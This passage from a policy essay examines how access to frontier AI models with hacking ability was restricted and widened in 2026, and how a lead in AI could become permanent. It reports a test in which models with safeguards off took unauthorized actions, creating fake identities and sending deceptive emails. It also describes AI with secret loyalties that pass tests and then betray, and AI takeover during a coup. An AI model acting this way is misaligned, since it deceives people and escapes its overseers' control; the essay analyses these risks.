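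On 26 June the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with US interests. That is a much vaguer test than whether one bypass still works. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access.

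In return, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to work with its testers, and set aside computing power for joint research. It also began drafting a common scale for bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would measure how far a bypass takes users beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's bypass would have scored close to zero on the first measure if Anthropic's tests were right. No agreed scale existed in June, so nobody could check whether the bypass was serious enough to justify a shutdown.

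Partners abroad had to wait longer, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over their access to Mythos 5 when the controls ended. These partners had little to bargain with. Anton Leicht told Axios that open Chinese models could be an attractive backup for some uses, but that no other country was close enough to the United States in data centers or chips to make the administration reconsider. The partners' position resembles that of citizens without an organized opposition, who can ask a ruler to open up but have no way to punish a refusal.

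### What Executive Order 14409 provides

Ten days before the directive, Trump had signed an order that was supposed to make this kind of decision more orderly. Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure for models with advanced hacking ability:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark, a secret test of how well models can hack, and set a threshold on it.
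2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get early access to help secure critical infrastructure.

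Developers take part voluntarily. The order adds that nothing in this section authorizes a mandatory license or clearance for releasing an AI model.

The government's stated reason is that advanced AI strengthens the country but also creates security problems that agencies have to handle together. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. To make use of the waiting time, the order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, and directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Anthropic's way of choosing partners tends to miss organizations like these, and a government has better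 reasons than a company to look after them.

Some press reports described the 30 days as a review before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, a legal critique of the order, points out that the 30 days come before release to trusted partners. The order puts no limit on how long those partners can have the model to themselves, so the public's wait is:

wait = government access (up to 30 days) + partners' early access (no limit)

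Just Security concludes that the government and a developer could keep a model within their circle indefinitely. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden read the procedure in much the same way. They expect a narrow release to partners after the government's access period, not an immediate public one. The order lists no conditions that would end early access, though even Sun Yat-sen's plan for China listed conditions for ending the period of tutelage.

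The clause about licensing also protects developers less than it seems. It limits only what officials may do under that section of the order, while another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers. The Commerce Department used one of those powers on 12 June. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the department's action a stark contradiction of the order. The two are probably legally compatible, but a developer who read the clause as a promise that the government would never stop a release would have been proved wrong within two weeks. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that fails to become a trusted partner can't appeal under it.

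Private lobbying did much to shape the final terms. Tillipman (2026) recounts in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that an earlier draft gave the government 90 days. The White House canceled a signing ceremony hours beforehand, reportedly after phone calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. Twelve days later, Trump signed a version that gave the government 30 days.

### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6

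Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the next day to about 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, OpenAI had known it might need to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) accepted the limit but argued that this kind of approval process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and partners abroad.

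The officials had some reason to be careful. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much output. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and the building blocks of attacks but didn't build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI rated it below "critical", the level in its safety policy that calls for stronger safeguards during development and before release.

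During the delay, CAISI ran further tests and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI also wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. It had already used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are tricks that defeat a model's safeguards across many situations. A short delay is more useful for work on safeguards than for repairing software, because the developer controls its own safeguards and doesn't have to wait for volunteers.

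On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release GPT-5.6 broadly. A White House official disputed this, telling Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026). OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the weeks before the release.

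### How voluntary it was

The White House official may have been literally correct, because OpenAI could wait for permission even though no law required it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic and interpreted the request with that in mind. Tillipman describes how an earlier contract dispute with Anthropic led the government to label the company a supply chain risk and order agencies to stop using its technology. A court temporarily blocked both measures, but by then other developers had seen what could happen to a company that defied the government. A developer refusing a request without suffering any consequences would be good evidence that the scheme is voluntary, but neither company did this in June.

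Tillipman also explains how the scheme could become compulsory without threats. An agency buying an AI system can give a better rating to a vendor whose model has gone through the government's evaluation. Once most vendors have had their models evaluated, the agency can make evaluation a requirement. Vendors then pass the requirement on to their own suppliers, so it reaches developers with no federal contract. Something similar happened with FedRAMP, which began as guidance on how agencies should authorize cloud services, became a practical condition of selling to them, and eventually became law.

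This seems more important in the long run than the treatment of Anthropic. It could continue under any president and doesn't depend on anyone acting in bad faith. It also makes the benchmark's secrecy a bigger problem, because a company could lose business over a standard it has never seen.

### The unpublished framework

By mid-July it was no longer clear who controlled the partner lists. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, relays a CNBC report that the lists for Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak, now needed government approval. Quartz (2026), also citing CNBC, adds that a new program, Gold Eagle, would create a central government body to decide which partners could join each launch. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Order 14409 had described a joint choice between developer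 and government, but a body that could refuse any partner would give the government more say than the developer.

On 4 August the White House presented OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies with the framework that the order required, and they agreed to it. The administration decided not to publish it. Nolan (2026) pieced together some of its contents in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said it didn't clearly define either condition. Developers may submit a nearly finished model for up to 30 days, and officials from several agencies review it. The public doesn't know who the trusted partners are.

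During the review, the developer's own employees would reportedly have only limited access to the model. This is encouraging, because a rule like that might help prevent accidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

The framework's treatment of open-weight models makes less sense. It appears to leave them out, even though GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, came out that same month. Washington can't easily persuade a Chinese developer to volunteer, so there may have been no better option. But American companies that publish weights didn't know whether they could submit their models, and some feared that customers would prefer closed models with apparent government approval.

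Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Tillipman, who criticizes the order, agrees that the test questions should stay confidential, because developers could train their models on them. That doesn't explain why the threshold, the meaning of "national-security risk" or the rules for choosing partners must be secret too. Before the order, CAISI had done this kind of testing under publicly announced agreements with five developers and completed more than 40 assessments. The order gave the deciding role to the NSA. A week later, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites, officials told CAISI to stop reporting publicly on its assessments while agencies carried out the order.

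Critics who otherwise disagree about regulation objected to this. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called it a "de facto licensing regime". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger rules, said a rulebook that only technology companies can read doesn't work. Representative Lori Trahan wanted a civilian agency in charge, and several senators wrote to the administration asking for information. The Center for American Progress said secrecy would let the administration, for example, accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee without anyone outside knowing.

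There is no evidence that anything like this has happened. The think tank also concedes that the June controls on Anthropic may have been legitimate and that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. It objects to one person holding this power without disclosure or court review. This objection is strong even for someone who trusts the current officials, because their successors will inherit the same arrangement.

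Ten weeks after the August meeting, the administration still hadn't published the framework. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter describes the accord's voluntary commitments in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor might help establish whether a company follows its own access rules, but none of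 these deadlines determines who gets early access or when it ends.

### Astra's five days

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, was more dangerous by the company's own measure, but access to it widened faster. OpenAI first slowed the release to add safety testing. After the Hugging Face break-in, it also paused some of its training, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated Astra the company's first model at the critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

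Two days later OpenAI released Astra to organizations in its Daybreak Access program, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). AWS announced general availability through Amazon's cloud service on 8 September in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra is now generally available on Amazon Bedrock* (2026).

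Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) describes the phased start as a chance for businesses to address vulnerabilities. Five days is very little time for that, since at the two slower repair rates in the earlier example, defenders would fix about 2% to 5% of the remaining flaws. The public relied almost entirely on Astra's safeguards and on OpenAI's decision to keep the strongest hacking functions for a few trusted testers.

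Semafor also reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban on Mythos on the day Astra came out. The Pentagon was therefore refusing to use an Anthropic model while other parts of the government were helping to decide who else could have it. The politics around Anthropic make it hard to tell how much of its treatment came from the risks of its models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that the government singled the company out as a public example of what it could do.

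### Mythos 5.2 and the verification programs

By December, Anthropic had replaced invitations with applications. Security teams can apply through its Cyber Verification Program, and biologists through a similar program for the life sciences. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, vetted organizations can use the company's most capable model for cybersecurity and biology, while everyone else can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards. The cybersecurity program also unlocks advanced hacking functions on some of Anthropic's less powerful models.

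An application process is fairer than two months of lobbying, because a small company without connections can at least apply. How fair it is in practice depends on whom Anthropic turns down and why, and its product page lists neither the number of approved organizations nor a rejection rate. Approved users give up some privacy, since by default Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor safety.

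Outside the restricted fields, the public misses very little. On a test of AI agents doing scientific research, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a difference Anthropic attributes to tasks that triggered the safeguards. A historian or an accountant would probably never notice the restriction, but it blocks most of what makes the model useful to a security researcher whom Anthropic has not approved.

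There are good reasons to keep some restrictions on the less guarded versions. In July the UK institute AISI tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 with internet access and key safeguards switched off. Nolan reports that the two models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute said the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviors, so the count somewhat overstates how serious the episode was. Still, expert testers failed to contain the models, and an ordinary company might do worse.

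The episode also supports RUSI's argument that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. The institute found this behavior because it could run the models without their usual safeguards, which the public can't do.

### What widened and what did not

Guarded versions reached the public within weeks or months, and each wait was shorter than the one before.

| Limited model | Limited access began | Guarded version opened | Wait | Who approved the first users |
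|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Early April | 9 June, as Fable 5 | About two months | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June | 9 July | 13 days | The US government |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 8 September | 5 days | OpenAI, with government approval if CNBC's sources were right |

Three launches are too few to show that waits will keep shrinking. The first row also compares two different models, and Fable 5 was unavailable for eighteen days soon after it opened. But the launches are evidence against the fear that models would stay with trusted partners indefinitely, at least for versions with safeguards. They are weaker evidence that developers will give up anything valuable, since neither company had to share control of its model.

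By contrast, Anthropic has not opened the least restricted versions, the Mythos models, to the general public in the eight months since it announced Mythos Preview. Access grew from about 50 organizations to about 200 by June, and later to anyone who passes verification. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it described wider access as a future goal but gave no date or condition. Just Security's warning about early access that never ends therefore fits this tier quite well. Permanent vetting may be right for a tool that can break into hospitals, but Anthropic should then defend it as permanent.

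Part of the decision about who gets access also moved from the companies to the government. This isn't bad in itself. Bruce Schneier had argued that one company shouldn't make these decisions alone, and an OpenAI executive told Politico much the same in June. A government can consider people who will never be a developer's customers, and voters can replace it. But it earns nothing by admitting more users, so it lacks the motive that has widened access most so far.

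Central approval could also leave a rejected applicant with no alternative. In the spring, a security company that Anthropic turned down could still try OpenAI. If one government body has to approve partners for both labs' programs, a company it rejects can't join either.

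## How a temporary lead in AI could become permanent

The developers that widened access in 2026 had rivals close behind and customers waiting to pay. Premise 4, that those in control then widen access, is much harder to judge for a developer whose lead keeps growing. Nobody has had such a lead yet, so the case for worry rests mainly on theory and comparisons with politics.

### Why a sincere promise can fail

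A holder who has promised to widen access will face a choice when the time comes. Let O be what opening is worth to the holder, K what keeping control is worth, F the penalty for breaking the promise, and p the chance of suffering that penalty. The holder opens up only if:

O ≥ K − pF

The penalty might be lost customers, a fine, a prosecution or a revolt. O and K cover everything the holder cares about, so a holder who values sharing power has a higher O. The table uses invented numbers to show how the choice can change as a lead grows.

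| Situation | O | K | p | F | K − pF | Does the holder open up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lead | 60 | 80 | 50% | 60 | 50 | Yes |
| Large lead | 90 | 200 | 20% | 60 | 188 | No |
| Large lead, certain penalty | 90 | 200 | 100% | 60 | 140 | No |
| Rivals have caught up | 50 | 55 | 50% | 60 | 25 | Yes |

A larger lead makes opening access more valuable, because customers will pay more for a better model, but in this example the value of keeping control rises much faster. A larger lead also makes a penalty less likely, since dissatisfied customers have nowhere else to go and officials may depend on the holder. If the chance of punishment is only 20%, the penalty would have to rise from 60 to 550 before the holder opened access.

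A promise to give up power later is not believable if the holder will then have the means and motive to break it. This is called the commitment problem. The holder may make the promise sincerely when its lead is small, then find a year later that keeping it requires giving up far more than it expected. The main dispute is whether, as the lead grows, the value to the holder of keeping access restricted rises faster than the value of broadening it. If a large lead is valuable mostly because the holder can sell access, the two rise together and the problem is fairly mild.

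In *Polyarchy*, Dahl reasoned about governments in much the same way. He thought a government was more likely to tolerate an opposition if toleration would harm it less or suppression would harm it more. Rearranging the inequality as pF ≥ K − O gives nearly the same comparison, with what the holder loses by refusing to open on the left and what it loses by opening on the right. So outsiders can make opening more likely by threatening the holder with a bigger penalty or by making it safer for the holder to open.

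In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study an extreme case in which the United States gains AI that would let it threaten other countries' survival and wants to convince them that it won't. In their model, an aggressive government holds back only if breaking its promise would hurt it at least as much as dominance would benefit it. They doubt that damage to its reputation would hurt it that much. Countries usually keep promises partly because they will have to deal with one another again, but a country with overwhelming power may no longer care about those future dealings. Its own voters may not mind a broken promise to a foreign rival either, especially if they benefit from it.

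A holder would also struggle to prove its good intentions in advance. It could spend heavily on safety research or charity, but this would cost the same whether or not it later kept its promise. Patell and Guest point out that an aggressive holder has even more to gain from being trusted, so it would be willing to spend as much. Even good evidence about the current leaders may not last, because leaders change their minds and successors replace them. Taiwan benefited from a change of leader, but an AI company or a government could just as easily get a worse one.

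In the second row of the table, opening access leaves the holder 98 worse off. If wide access were worth 300 to the public, the public could pay the holder 150 to open up, and both sides would gain. But the holder could take the money and keep control, or the public could stop paying once it had the weights. In a laboratory experiment on this kind of problem, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (*The Political Coase Theorem*) found that players reached better outcomes when they had more ways to commit themselves, even if some players had more ways than others. Laboratory stakes are tiny by comparison, but the result suggests that even one-sided commitments are worth having.

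Such commitments are easiest to get early. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that a binding agreement between people and AI systems is most likely to work if the weaker side makes it while it still has leverage, because the stronger side may later find ways around enforcement and because the terms reflect who had power when they were agreed. The same reasoning applies to the public and an AI developer. In the table, the time to ask for a guarantee is when the lead is small, even though a guarantee seems least necessary then.

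### A danger threshold that keeps moving

A developer can stay ahead of the public permanently even if it keeps every promise to broaden access. Suppose it finishes a new model every six months and opens each one to the public after twelve months of preparation. Every restriction ends on time, yet the public is always two models behind. If more dangerous models need eighteen months of preparation, the gap grows to three models.

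In the August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to add restrictions one scare at a time. An official might first ask whether people could strip the safeguards from open weights. Once the government has restricted open weights, someone might ask whether rivals could copy a hosted model by training on its answers, then whether a paying customer could get around its safeguards, and then whether thieves could steal it from a badly protected data center. These questions are all reasonable, but developers can usually answer only that the danger is unlikely or will take time to arrive, which is not enough for an official who would be blamed if something went wrong.

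Leicht thinks each restriction will start out too broad and be narrowed after protests, but that part of it will remain. Agencies that review models may be able to hold one back without refusing it, by taking longer over the tests or returning a call on Monday instead of Friday. At each step, people see a real danger and are grateful that somebody acted, so the best AI may be kept from the public without anyone openly deciding to do so.

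Later events only partly fit this prediction. Leicht wrote that the trend was constant, but a month later OpenAI widened access to GPT-6 Astra within days. His prediction fits the less guarded Mythos models better.

### Early users who profit from exclusivity

The people who get access first may come to oppose giving it to anyone else. In *Winners Take All*, Hellman (1998) found something similar in former communist countries. Many economists had expected market reforms to hurt people at first and help them later. They worried that laid-off workers and poor pensioners would vote against the reforms, so they advised governments to insulate themselves from these voters until the benefits arrived.

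The most common obstacles to reform came from its early winners. Managers who had become owners of their firms were stripping the assets. Bankers opposed efforts to stabilize the economy because they were making enormous profits from distorted financial markets, and local officials kept new businesses out of their regions to protect monopolies. These people had accepted the start of reform and didn't want communism back, but they wanted the reforms to stop halfway, while they could still profit from what remained of the old system.

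Output fell most in countries that stopped halfway. By 1994, it was 83% of its 1989 level in the most advanced reformers and 72% in the slowest, but only 65% and 57% in the two groups in between. Income also became more concentrated under partial reform than under either full reform or very little. Countries that often replaced their leaders tended to reform further, contrary to what the advice about insulation would predict. Hellman cautions that this doesn't establish cause and effect, and the advanced reformers may have had other advantages from the start.

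Slantchev (2005), in *The Political Economy of Simultaneous Transitions*, tested both theories on 25 former communist countries, measuring the success of reform by inflation and economic growth. Democracies did better than other governments when unemployment was low. When it was high, they did equally well on short-term reforms and better on long-term ones. This is good evidence that angry losers did not wreck reform. It supports Hellman's account of the winners only indirectly, because Slantchev could not measure their influence. Hellman's theory also suggests that insecure governments should reform more, but Slantchev found that security made no difference in democracies and that more secure governments did slightly better elsewhere.

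For AI, the effect probably depends on how a partner uses the model. A bank that repairs its own software with a restricted model loses little when another bank gets the same model. A security company that sells the flaws it finds could lose its whole advantage. It could resist wider access without openly campaigning against it, by supporting vetting rules that are too expensive for new competitors. This is still a prediction, because the lobbying that Axios reported in 2026 came from organizations seeking access. But if Hellman is right, a developer that wants to widen access should worry more about opposition from its favored partners than about complaints from people on the waiting list.

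### AI that speeds up AI research

A developer can also use a restricted model to build the next one. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), estimate that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total intellectual work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total. Once AI can replace human researchers, they expect a century of technological progress in less than a decade. A developer that keeps its best model for its own staff would benefit from this faster progress before anyone else.

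MacAskill and Moorhouse use a toy example to show how a small head start could grow. Two groups follow the same path of economic growth, and one is further along it by a fixed time, c. At time t, the leader's economy is larger than the follower's by this factor:

e^((t + c)^n − t^n)

If n is 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. If n is greater than 1, the growth rate rises over time. The table shows the formula's results for a leader that is one period ahead.

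| Time | Leader's advantage with steady exponential growth (n = 1) | Leader's advantage with accelerating growth (n = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 times | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 20 times |
| 2 | 2.7 times | 148 times |
| 3 | 2.7 times | 1,097 times |

In every row, the follower still reaches the leader's current size exactly one period later. So even accelerating growth doesn't make a lead permanent by itself. The leader also has to use its larger advantage to stop the follower from catching up.

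Whoever leads in AI might be able to keep rivals from catching up. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a leader could buy up scarce minerals and chip-making materials, file patents on an unprecedented scale, or influence regulations in its own favor. Leicht adds that a government could use advanced AI to watch for rival projects and monitor the production and use of advanced chips. The leader might thus use the AI itself to find and block other developers, which was not possible with many earlier technologies, such as the printing press.

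But the assumption that growth accelerates may be wrong for AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would speed up less in fields that need slow or expensive experiments. AI experiments need a lot of computing power, so a thousand extra automated researchers may have to wait for the same chips. If so, the real situation would be closer to the middle column of the table.

### Taking over a state with AI

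The most extreme route starts with a company or a faction inside a government and ends with control of the country. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe several ways in which a very small group could do this, even in an established democracy:

- Political or military leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them personally.
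- The head of an AI project could build systems with a secret loyalty, which pass the government's tests and betray it once they are in use.
- A few insiders could have sole use of a model that is extremely good at hacking, strategy and weapons design, and use it to gain power until they can take over.

The last of these depends directly on restricted access. Restriction also makes a secret loyalty harder to catch, because fewer outsiders can examine the model. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that foreign enemies could hijack an automated army through a cyberattack, and that a president could use one to stay in office illegally. They also think a leading company might build such an army from scratch if robots could make more robots quickly. That scenario is much more speculative than the danger from people who already command an army.

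### Rulers who no longer need people

Past autocrats needed soldiers to put down protests, officials to carry out orders, and workers whose output they could tax, and any of these people could refuse. In 1988, for example, Chilean commanders would not back General Pinochet. Most of the penalty in the inequality comes from people who can refuse.

Rulers' need for support also gave them a reason to accept limits. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, Roger Myerson explains that someone who wants to seize or defend power has to promise rewards to supporters. The supporters have little reason to believe a leader who is immune to outside pressure, since he can cheat them after winning. He can recruit them more easily if he accepts an institution, such as a council or court, through which they could jointly punish him. Some constitutional limits may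 therefore have begun as a way for rulers to attract followers.

AI systems that did the work of soldiers and officials would remove both restraints. A ruler would have fewer people who could refuse an order and would not have to accept limits on his power to win their trust. Loyalty might also last longer. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Human supporters grow old, change their minds and raise children who disagree with them, which is one reason dictatorships eventually change.

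Oil states are a rough precedent for part of this, because a ruler who can live on oil revenue depends less on taxpayers. But that ruler still needs people to guard the wells and the palace. AI could provide both the income and the guards, so a ruler who had it might be considerably safer than any oil monarch.

No ruler can yet hold power without other people's cooperation. Armies still depend on soldiers, and AI systems depend on people who run power stations, repair data centers and make chips. For some time, automation would probably shrink the group a ruler needs without eliminating it. That is still dangerous, because a few hundred engineers are easier to bribe or watch than a million soldiers. But those engineers would also have unusual influence if they all refused to cooperate.

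A ruler who uses AI to avoid depending on people becomes dependent on the AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who uses AI to seize power has to trust it, and cannot easily have people keep it under control at the same time. An attempted coup could therefore make it very easy for AI systems with aims of their own to take over. This risk should discourage careful plotters, though reckless ones may assume their AI is loyal.

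### Reasons to expect wider access anyway

AI companies have a financial motive to share that ordinary dictators lack, because they earn money by selling access to their models. A developer that keeps a model to itself gives up revenue every day, which probably explains much of why access widened so quickly in 2026. But this motive applies mainly to guarded access, not to releasing weights or sharing decisions.

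Even the motive to sell guarded access could weaken, because a chip that is answering customers' questions can't be used for research. Suppose an hour on a chip brings in $3 from customers. If using that hour for research on the company's next model is worth $2, the company will sell it. But if AI research becomes productive enough to make the hour worth $5, the company will do better to use the chip itself. It would therefore be a worrying sign if a developer suddenly cut back on serving customers despite strong demand, unless it was just short of chips.

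Competition also pushes companies to broaden access. A company that withholds a model loses customers to a rival that offers something similar, so withholding becomes less attractive relative to release. This works only while the rivals behave differently. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both withheld the weaknesses they had found in cryptography, probably for good reasons, and a government that approves access to every leading model could keep all the rivals behaving alike. Leicht doubts that the companies would resist much. The government needs them to stay ahead of other countries, they need its goodwill to keep operating, and some of their leaders are frightened enough of their own systems to welcome the help.

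Current leads are also short. A developer several months ahead may not have time to take over anything, and outsiders then need its promises to hold only until they catch up. Patell and Guest make a similar point about countries, and add that rivals who are unsure whether AI can bring dominance will need less reassurance. They think this is far from clear, because the leading country would also have to protect itself from nuclear retaliation. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, and this did not give it permanent control over the Soviet Union.

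But a lead of a few months could matter more in the future. If AI made technology advance ten times as fast, as MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could, a six-month lead would equal about five years of progress at today's speed. A five-year lead is not always decisive, as the nuclear example shows, but it would make current experience with short leads a poor guide.

Wide access might also help someone seize power. People can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, so a group planning a coup could use one that never refused requests and that nobody else monitored. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about small groups using AI to design biological weapons for blackmail. Equal access would not make everyone equally powerful, since a government with an army and a thousand data centers could do far more with the same model than its opponents.

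This is a good reason not to release every model to everyone, but a poor reason to leave the best models with a single group. A coup usually depends on an advantage over the people who would try to stop it. If courts, legislators, opposition parties and several independent companies can use models of similar quality, a plotter's advantage is much smaller, even if the public cannot use those models. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves want many parties, within and across countries, to keep access to the most advanced AI.

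### Which restrictions are dangerous

The most worrying way to restrict a model is to keep it secret and use it only internally. The developer can then speed up its own research and insiders can use the model's full abilities, while outsiders cannot punish a broken promise about a system they don't know exists. A limit on the developer's own staff, like the one reportedly included in the White House's August framework, can therefore matter more than a limit on customers.

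Restricting access to a model is more dangerous if one organization holds the model than if several independent ones do. If only one holds it, nobody else can offer a substitute, check that organization's claims, or notice that it has started to use the model differently. Partners who depend on the developer for access don't count as independent holders.

The danger increases further if the state and the company act together. Normally a government could punish a company that abused its lead, and a company could refuse to help a government that abused its power, but neither has much reason to do so if they share the benefits. Leicht worries especially about secrecy, because once the important information is classified, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to make decisions. A restriction run by a civilian agency, with published rules and outside testers, would be safer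 even if it covered the same models.

Limits on particular uses of a widely available model are much less dangerous. Ordinary users of Fable 5.2, for example, can still compete with vetted organizations in nearly everything outside the blocked fields, so even if the vetting is unfair to a security researcher, it need not help anyone take over a country.

Keeping a single discovery secret is also usually less dangerous, because the discovery doesn't help its holders make the next one. The cryptography findings are a partial exception, because an intelligence agency that could read other people's messages would gain a lot of power and have a reason to keep the secret. That advantage should shrink as banks, companies and governments switch to the new standards, whether or not the agency wants it to.

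## Rules that could make broadening happen

Because of the commitment problem, a developer's promise to widen access may not hold once its lead has grown, so outsiders need rules that somebody else can enforce. Six devices could do some of this work:

| Device | What it binds | Who could enforce it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| End date | The length of the restriction | A court, a regulator or a partner with a contract | The holder gets one extension after another |
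| Test that triggers the next stage | The reasons for waiting | Whoever runs the test | The test measures the wrong thing, or someone games it |
| Outside decider | The choice to open or wait | The decider, if it can give orders | It depends on the holder for information, or fears blame |
| Several holders | One holder's power to keep the system to itself | The other holders | They all have the same reasons to wait |
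| Right of appeal | Decisions about particular applicants | A reviewer who didn't make the decision | The appeal takes too long |
| Early access for evaluators | What the holder can hide | The evaluators, by publishing | They can warn but can't order anything |

### End dates

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Whoever holds power under the rule then has to make the case for keeping it, as Pinochet had to in Chile's 1988 plebiscite.

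Governments seldom use expiry clauses, but they do seem to work in emergencies. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of rules against misinformation, found that these clauses were uncommon except in measures from the COVID-19 pandemic, many of which had them. Those pandemic measures make up a substantial share of the 34 rules in the survey that governments later repealed or withdrew. Governments might have dropped some of them after the pandemic anyway. But Taiwan's emergency provisions, which had no expiry date, lasted until 1991.

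How well an end date limits a restriction depends on how hard the date is to change. Suppose a restriction comes up for renewal every three months and has a 90% chance of being extended each time. It then has a 43% chance of lasting at least two years past its first end date.

AI companies don't always keep even small promises about timing. *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) compared the notice companies promised before shutting down a model with the notice they gave. The comparison was possible in only two cases, and both companies fell short. Mistral gave three months instead of six, and OpenAI gave three months for a version of GPT-4.1, less than its policy stated, although that policy allows exceptions for safety or compliance. Two cases are weak evidence, but these companies had much less at stake than a developer giving up exclusive use of a model. An end date that appears only in a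 company's own policy therefore deserves limited trust.

A date can also arrive before defenders are ready. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers this problem in a treaty that would cap the computing power used to train AI. Finke rates a fixed time limit as easy to verify, because anyone can check a calendar, but low in accuracy, because the danger may not have passed by then. As a compromise, Finke recommends a five-year treaty, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the countries couldn't agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end.

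A developer could use the same structure with a four-month deadline and a single two-month extension if an outside body finds a specific danger. Open models take about that long to catch up in hacking anyway. Executive Order 14409 is weaker because it sets no deadline for ending trusted partners' head start.

### Tests that trigger the next stage

A published test can tie wider access to how dangerous a model is. For example, a developer could promise to open a model once skilled testers have failed to defeat its safeguards. Finke describes a trial by Zou and colleagues in which well-rewarded testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system. They often got harmful output, but none did so on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A developer that had relied on the first result would have been overconfident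 in its safeguards.

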